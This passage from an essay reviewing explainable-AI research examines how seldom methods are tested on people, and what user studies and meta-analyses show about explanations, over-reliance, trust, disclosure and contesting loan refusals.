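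None of these larger studies repeated the stricter 2017 test of whether a paper based its method on research about how people explain things. Suh and colleagues left that for later work, partly because they found the original criteria unclear. The claim that researchers don't use theories of explanation is plausible, and Rong and colleagues give it good support for papers with user studies. For the whole field, the evidence is still mostly citations, which are a poor measure of use.

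### Whether researchers study institutions

The evidence about institutions is the most limited. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 20 questions about each paper, covering methods, definitions, metrics and applications, but none about organisations, law or accountability. Suh and colleagues didn't ask about these last three topics either.

The closest thing to a count is *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, the review of papers from AIES and FAccT, two conferences on AI ethics and fairness. It began with 235 papers that mentioned trustworthiness and kept the 43 that seriously engaged with it. The reviewers conclude that these papers focus on the properties of systems and the perceptions of users, and pay too little attention to regulation, corporate governance and market incentives.

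That conclusion is a judgement, and one of the review's figures makes it less clear-cut. More than a quarter of the papers, 12 of 43, concerned the trustworthiness of the institution that developed the AI, so the subject was not totally neglected. The review is also about trustworthiness in general, so it can't show how often explanation researchers consider the organisations that will provide the explanations.

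Still, AIES and FAccT exist to bring computer scientists together with lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. If attention to governance is patchy there, it is unlikely to be better at machine learning conferences. The review also found that 34 of the 43 papers did not explicitly verify or validate their findings about trustworthiness. It attributes this to a lack of realistic data and of collaboration between disciplines.

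*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) covers 101,919 AI papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2014 and 2024, and classifies each author by the subjects of their earlier publications. The conclusion in its title seems to contradict Jacovi, who found that explainable AI was becoming more multidisciplinary. Both may be right, because Jacovi counted any combination of disciplines, and medicine accounted for much of the growth outside computer science. Explainable AI could have become more multidisciplinary without gaining many social scientists.

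Plenty of scholars study institutions, including Selbst and Barocas, Ananny and Crawford, and the many researchers whose work Deng and colleagues reviewed. The complaint that explanation research neglects social science is accurate only in the narrower sense that this work has had little effect on the methods computer scientists build. Even the guide by Dhar and colleagues, which starts from what different groups need, offers only methods that explain the model.

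### The case for the defence

Some researchers would accept most of these figures but deny that they reveal a fault. One reply is that a field can divide its labour, with engineers inventing methods and HCI researchers finding out which ones work. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that user studies are more common at HCI conferences, which they left out.

This arrangement would work well if the engineers took notice of the results. Rong and colleagues cite earlier work finding that explainable AI was growing separately in the two communities. Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise say that HCI researchers routinely ask what an explanation is supposed to help someone do, while machine-learning papers frequently omit this question. An HCI study showing that a method fails does little good if the next paper on that method doesn't mention it.

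A second reply is that early work doesn't need a user study. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg themselves did not want every paper to include an experiment on people, and they accepted substitute tests for methods in early development. Suh and colleagues are stricter, and compare an untested explanation with a drug that a company sells without clinical trials. But their comparison also supports the reply. Much drug research involves cells or animals, and nobody expects each of those papers to include a trial, as long as somebody runs one before patients take the drug.

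For this reason, no percentage of papers can show whether the field neglects social science. Suppose that every explanation method led to one paper that introduced it, nine that refined or applied it, and one that tested it thoroughly on people. Only about 9 per cent of the papers would contain a user study, even though every method had been properly tested. A better measure, which none of these counts provides, would be the share of methods in actual use that someone has tested for that use.

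However, the available figures don't suggest that the field works this way. New methods greatly outnumber user studies at the conferences that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined. Mainali and Weber found that most people who apply the methods don't check the explanations either.

The defence is strongest for basic science. Moshkovitz and colleagues direct their criticism at methods that are supposed to help people, and exempt research on a model's internals whose main aim is to understand deep learning. This exemption could cover much recent work, since 19 per cent of their 617 papers were mainly about mechanistic interpretability and 31 per cent about concepts, including sparse autoencoders, with some papers in both groups. But 76 per cent of the 617 papers discussed or demonstrated some concrete benefit, such as finding faults in a model, so most of the researchers were evidently interested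 in more than theory.

Scientists in other subjects also use explanation methods to make discoveries. A biologist who uses SHAP to find a gene worth investigating can test the idea in a laboratory, whether or not the public can follow the SHAP values. Suh and colleagues accept this exception but suspect that it covers few papers. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) gives them some support. It reports that 56 of 1,151 scientific articles mentioning interpretable machine learning or related terms (4.9 per cent) were confirmed to have used explanations for discovery. This is a lower bound, because the study's filter may have missed some.

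None of these replies helps a researcher who claims that a new method will let refused applicants understand why they were refused. The researcher can test that claim only with applicants or people much like them.

### Why the gap persists

Miller and colleagues published their complaint in 2017, and researchers have cited it more and more often since. If so many people know about it, we need to explain why most papers still don't test their explanations on people.

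The simplest reason is that user studies take longer and cost more than running a program on a standard dataset. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that this puts machine-learning researchers off, though only as an impression. The relevant reading is also daunting. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg mention several hundred articles on explanation, all written for a different audience, and say that nobody should expect AI researchers to work through them.

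Publication seems to reward new methods. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) recalls helping to organise a workshop in 2023 to attract papers on real applications, but it received few. The organisers wondered whether the useful work was being done where they couldn't see it, in companies or other academic fields, so they surveyed people who had used explanation methods.

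The main results of the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues come from 34 people, 24 of them academics, who described a recent project. Half intended their explanations at least partly for experts outside machine learning, and ten intended them for non-experts.

| What the 34 respondents reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented | 18 |
| Chose a method because it was popular | 16 |
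| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 10 |
| Checked explanations against expert knowledge | 15 |
| Checked them with a user study | 4 |
| Did not know how to check their quality | 15 |
| Found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users | 15 |
| Wanted to comply with regulations | 3 |

Even so, 26 of the 34 said the method had helped them significantly or moderately. The sample is small, and satisfied users may have been more willing to take part. But if people choose a method for convenience and are happy with it without testing it, its inventors have little reason to run a user study. Only three respondents mentioned regulations, so the legal demand for explanations had not yet put much pressure on this group either.

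Thilo Hagendorff gave a more general explanation in his 2020 article *The Ethics of AI Ethics*. He argued that principles such as explainability, privacy and fairness are the easiest to express mathematically, so people tend to implement them through technical solutions. Ethical guidelines contain much less on matters such as care or social responsibility, for which nobody can write a program. Morley and colleagues suspected the same when they found so many tools for explicability.

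The figures from Moshkovitz and colleagues complicate this account. If researchers were drawn to explainability because they could define it mathematically, we would expect them to define it. Only 11 per cent of the 617 papers formally defined their goal, the same share as included a user study, while 56 per cent reported tests of faithfulness. Researchers may instead be drawn to explainability because they can calculate a score, whether or not they have decided what it should measure.

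That would also explain why the field neglects theory of every kind. Reviewers can easily compare methods by their scores on a standard test, so a method with a good score is easy to publish. They have no such score for a careful definition or a year of interviews with loan applicants.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat defining a problem and designing an evaluation as contributions in their own right. Pičulin and colleagues want the AI community to give good user studies more credit. Conferences could do both without waiting for researchers to agree on a theory of explanation. They could start by asking researchers either to test a method on the particular group they claim it helps or to drop the claim.

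## Whether explanations help the people they are meant for

Researchers have tested explanations on people in hundreds of studies, so we can check some of the benefits promised in the principles. An explanation might help people understand a system, make better decisions with it, trust it only when it deserves trust, or challenge its decisions. It may do one of these things but fail at the others, and researchers have studied some of them far more than the rest.

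### Understanding a model and noticing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, that tested whether readable models help their users. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some could see how the model worked, for example that it added $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight, but for ordinary apartments both versions gave the same rounded price.

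People who saw the readable two-fact model understood it best, judging by how well they guessed its predictions. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw an opaque eight-fact model followed theirs. They would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which badly overvalued the apartment. People who could see the model's rule for bathrooms corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second, which used lower prices. These figures come from the usual conversion of the published test statistics.

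In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it also disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the model's details distracted people from the apartment itself. Similarly, a loan officer could check every subtraction in the formula and fail to notice that the debt record belonged to someone else.

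The participants were members of the public using one simple model, so the results may not hold for specialists. The results also don't show that readable models are useless, because the researchers had read the model's coefficients to know which apartment the model would get wrong, and an auditor could do the same.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Many early studies found that people made better decisions with an AI that gave explanations than they did alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all these studies the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would raise their scores.

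They therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. Each group had about 100 people.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent, better than either alone. People who also saw an explanation reached 88 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, even when experts wrote them.

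That overall result hid two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, though not on the book reviews. A person's accuracy with the AI's help is

a × r + (1 − a) × w

where a is how often the AI is right, r is how often the person is right in those cases, and w is how often the person is right when the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI is right 84 per cent of the time, and an explanation raises r from 95 to 97 per cent but lowers w from 60 to 50. Overall accuracy hardly moves, from 89.4 to 89.5 per cent. With an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, the same explanation would raise accuracy by 1.4 points, and a researcher might report a success.

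A fair test therefore needs a group that gets the AI's answer without an explanation, so that the benefit of the answer isn't attributed to the explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) included such a group and found that the AI's predictions generally improved people's decisions, but that explaining the predictions had no conclusive benefit.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles, all about choosing between categories. The effects below are differences between group averages, measured in standard deviations.

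| Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no help | 0.52 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |

The average person given an AI's answer and an explanation did better than about 70 per cent of people without help (an effect of 0.52), but better than only about 54 per cent of those who saw the AI's answer alone (an effect of 0.09). When Haag left out the studies with a high risk of bias, the benefit of explanations fell to 0.07 and could have been zero. The benefit did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

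*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI provided an explanation made no significant difference.

In October 2026 the same team released a much larger analysis of generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and drew 1,955 results from 420 papers. This time, the gain from working with AI rather than alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. That is the most encouraging large result so far, but it compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. The team calls this part of the analysis exploratory. Haag's estimate compares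 groups within the same experiments, so it is a better guide to what explanations add.

### Feedback and professional users

Explanations may help only if people can learn when to believe them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each decision. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the plausible range included zero.

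None of the 74 papers varied the feedback within an experiment, so something else could explain the difference. In the review tasks, Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they were right, and explanations still added nothing. If feedback does matter, explanations are less likely to help in lending, because lenders wait years for feedback on approved applicants and never get it on refused ones.

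Most participants in these studies were not professionals, but in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), experts did real tasks from their own work. Some used an opaque AI, and others used one that also produced heatmaps. In the manufacturing task, the median error rate with heatmaps was a fifth of the rate without them. One plausible reason is that a heatmap shows an inspector where to look, and the inspector can then see whether there is a defect.

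Doctors often can't check an answer so easily. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without AI. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it also produced a heatmap of the chest X-ray.

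The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The heatmaps showed that the biased models were using irrelevant parts of the image, but this did not reliably protect the clinicians from the bad advice.

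### How an explanation makes wrong advice persuasive

Over-reliance means following an AI's advice when it is wrong. An explanation ought to prevent this by exposing bad reasoning, but it can do the opposite. Suppose a loan officer gets a recommendation to refuse our applicant, whose debt record is false:

1. The AI recommends refusal and cites high debt.
2. To check this, the officer would have to open the file and compare the debt record with the applicant's bank statements.
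3. That takes effort, and high debt is a sensible reason, so the officer treats the explanation as a sign that the system is competent.
4. The officer refuses the loan without checking the record.

The reason would pass a test of faithfulness, because the formula did subtract points for high debt.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to interrupt the third step. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75 per cent of cases. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others were subject to a form of cognitive forcing, in which they had to ask for the suggestion and explanation, wait 30 seconds for them, or make their own choice first. The researchers analysed results from 199 people.

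| Help from the AI | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, people who immediately saw its explanation followed its suggestion 64 per cent of the time. Cognitive forcing reduced this to 48 per cent, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations, but people who had no AI still did much better on those meals. Nobody saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the harm came from each.

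Cognitive forcing was most helpful to people who enjoy hard thinking. But Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI was both wrong and unsure, explanations of individual predictions increased over-reliance among these people and reduced it among people who don't enjoy hard thinking. Perhaps an explanation is more likely to persuade people who read it closely.

Language models make the problem worse because they can write a fluent case for almost any answer. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their facts or logic. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles with help from an AI.

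| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Probability of the prediction | 75.8% | 37.5% |

If these rates held elsewhere, the written explanation would lead to more correct answers whenever the AI was right more than about 72 per cent of the time. A lender with an accurate model might therefore prefer written explanations. But its loan officers would be less likely to notice the rare cases in which the model was wrong about an applicant. In the experiment, neither kind of extra information significantly improved overall accuracy.

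### Why placebo explanations are the right control

Social psychologists have found that people are more likely to grant a request that comes with a reason, even an empty one, such as asking to use a photocopier "because I have to make copies". In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues looked for the same effect with software that recommended food. Their 30 participants saw no explanation, a real one, or an empty one. The empty explanation seemed to produce about as much trust as the real one, though 30 people are too few to rule out a difference.

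Expecting help from AI can also affect how people perform. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people worked faster and better when they believed an AI was helping them, even though there was no AI and the researchers had told them it would perform badly. A good experiment therefore needs several comparisons.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| AI's answer against no help | The effect of the advice and of expecting help |
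| Placebo explanation against answer alone | The effect of being given any reason |
| Real explanation against placebo | The effect of what the explanation tells people |

Only the last comparison tests whether an explanation informs people. The placebo must also look convincing, or people will notice that something is missing. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes a solution, which is to use a real explanation written for a different case. It has the same style and vocabulary but doesn't fit the case in front of the reader.

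Participants in that experiment judged how large a model's error was. All of them saw the model's inputs and SHAP values, and some also read an explanation written by a language model. They were right 45.0 per cent of the time without the written explanation, 47.9 per cent with the real one and 45.8 per cent with the placebo. These differences are well within what chance could produce. The real explanation made participants significantly more confident, and the placebo did so almost as clearly.

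Placebo explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to say whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Fewer people followed an AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. The participants probably already had opinions about the songs, and a silly explanation may have given them a reason to keep those opinions.

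### Trust, and telling people that AI was involved

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that people generally trust AI more when it is more explainable, although the results vary widely between studies. More trust is an improvement only if the systems deserve it. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more did worse on the meals it got wrong. A better measure of warranted trust is how much more often people accept good advice than bad advice, and the studies of over-reliance give little sign that explanations increase that difference.

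Disclosing the use of AI, a simpler kind of transparency than explanation, can reduce trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments in which professors, managers, designers, investment funds and others either did or did not say that they had used AI in their work. People had less trust in those who disclosed it. The drop persisted when the researchers changed the wording and when disclosure was compulsory. It was smaller but still present among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. They attribute the drop to a feeling that using AI for such work is not quite legitimate.

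This gives people who hide their use of AI an advantage, at least until someone finds out. In the last experiment, people were trusted even less when a third party exposed their use of AI than when they admitted it themselves. A lender deciding whether to mention that it uses a model would have to weigh a small but certain loss of trust against a possible larger one, and might well say nothing.

Lower trust is a poor argument against disclosing the use of AI, because the lost trust depended on people not knowing something they cared about. Some of them may be wrong to care, and a patient who rejects good advice because a doctor used AI is worse off, but the way to address that is to provide evidence that the advice is good. Lenders that don't disclose their use of AI have an advantage over those that do, which is a reason to require disclosure from every lender, so that honest ones don't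 lose customers to the rest.

The loan applicant also needs disclosure, regardless of how it affects trust, because someone who doesn't know that an automated system refused the loan won't think to ask for a human to review the decision.

### Judging an explanation by the decision it improves

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, writing with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, argues that researchers should say which decision an explanation is supposed to improve and how they expect people to use it. Hullman's summary, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, defines a decision problem as the available actions, the uncertain facts that determine which action is best, the information people have, and a rule for scoring the result. Once these are specified, researchers can calculate the most an explanation could achieve, before testing it on anyone.

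Suppose again that the lender earns £1,000 on a good loan and loses £4,000 on a bad one. Half the applicants have a 30 per cent chance of defaulting and half have a 5 per cent chance. An officer who can't tell the groups apart does best by approving everyone, which earns an average of £125 per applicant. An officer who can tell them apart approves only the safer half and earns an average of £375 per applicant. An explanation that helps the officer understand the application can therefore be worth at most £250 per applicant.

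If the two groups had default rates of 17 and 18 per cent, the officer should approve both anyway, so an experiment on that task would find no benefit from even the best explanation. Some of the disappointing results in the meta-analyses may come from tasks like this, so those results don't prove that the explanations were bad.

Hullman, Guo and Ustun also recommend checking what people already know. If officers can already distinguish the two groups from the application form, an explanation can add little. Researchers would run an experiment only after both checks, and would then compare the improvement they found with the maximum.

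Under this approach, a perfectly rational officer who had the facts of the case and the model's prediction would learn nothing from most explanations, because they are calculated from that same information. Real officers overlook things, so an explanation can help by pointing them to a fact they missed.

One reader objected that an explanation can be valuable even when it lowers the score. A loan officer might approve someone after learning that the AI had recommended refusal because the applicant was transgender and so had less secure work. The officer would have rejected both the AI's advice and its goal. Hullman agrees that a full account should cover cases where researchers have defined the decision problem wrongly. Such cases may be common among the decisions that matter most to people's rights.

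### Whether explanations help people contest decisions

Hullman's proof about rational officers doesn't apply to our refused applicant. The officer already has the facts that the model used, but the applicant may not know that the lender has a record of high debt. Even a perfectly rational applicant would learn something from the letter. The applicant also knows whether the debt exists, so they can recognise a false record without judging the model's reasoning.

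The results about over-reliance may therefore overstate the risk for applicants. In most of those experiments, people had to work out the answer from the same information the AI had. Someone who has never borrowed money is unlikely to accept a false debt record just because a letter states it fluently. The risk is greater when the records are correct but the rule is unfair, because the applicant then has to judge the lender's reasoning.

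None of the meta-analyses measures whether explanations help people contest a decision or get a better one next time. Haag's includes only studies that measured how accurately people did a task with the AI's help. These studies provide some evidence about whether explanations help a loan officer, but very little about whether they help the applicant. Even the result for counterfactuals, an effect of −0.02, comes from people classifying cases rather than trying to change their own situation.

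Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) studied the perspective of people subject to algorithmic decisions in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asking 267 people to judge an imaginary process for approving loans. Explanations made participants think the process gave information more fairly, and a chance to contest the decision made them think the procedure itself was fairer. But people can consider a process fair and still miss a mistake in it, so the study doesn't show that explanations help anyone win an appeal.

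Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by giving volunteers an invented financial history and a refusal letter. Some of the refusals would be based on a false debt record. Some letters would give the real reason, some would give a reason written for another applicant, and some would give none. The researchers would count how many people disputed the false records and how many disputed correct ones, since a letter that made everyone complain would not help people tell the two apart.

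To test whether an explanation helps people get a rejection reversed, researchers could ask each volunteer what they would change before applying again, then run the lender's formula with those changes and count how many would get the loan.
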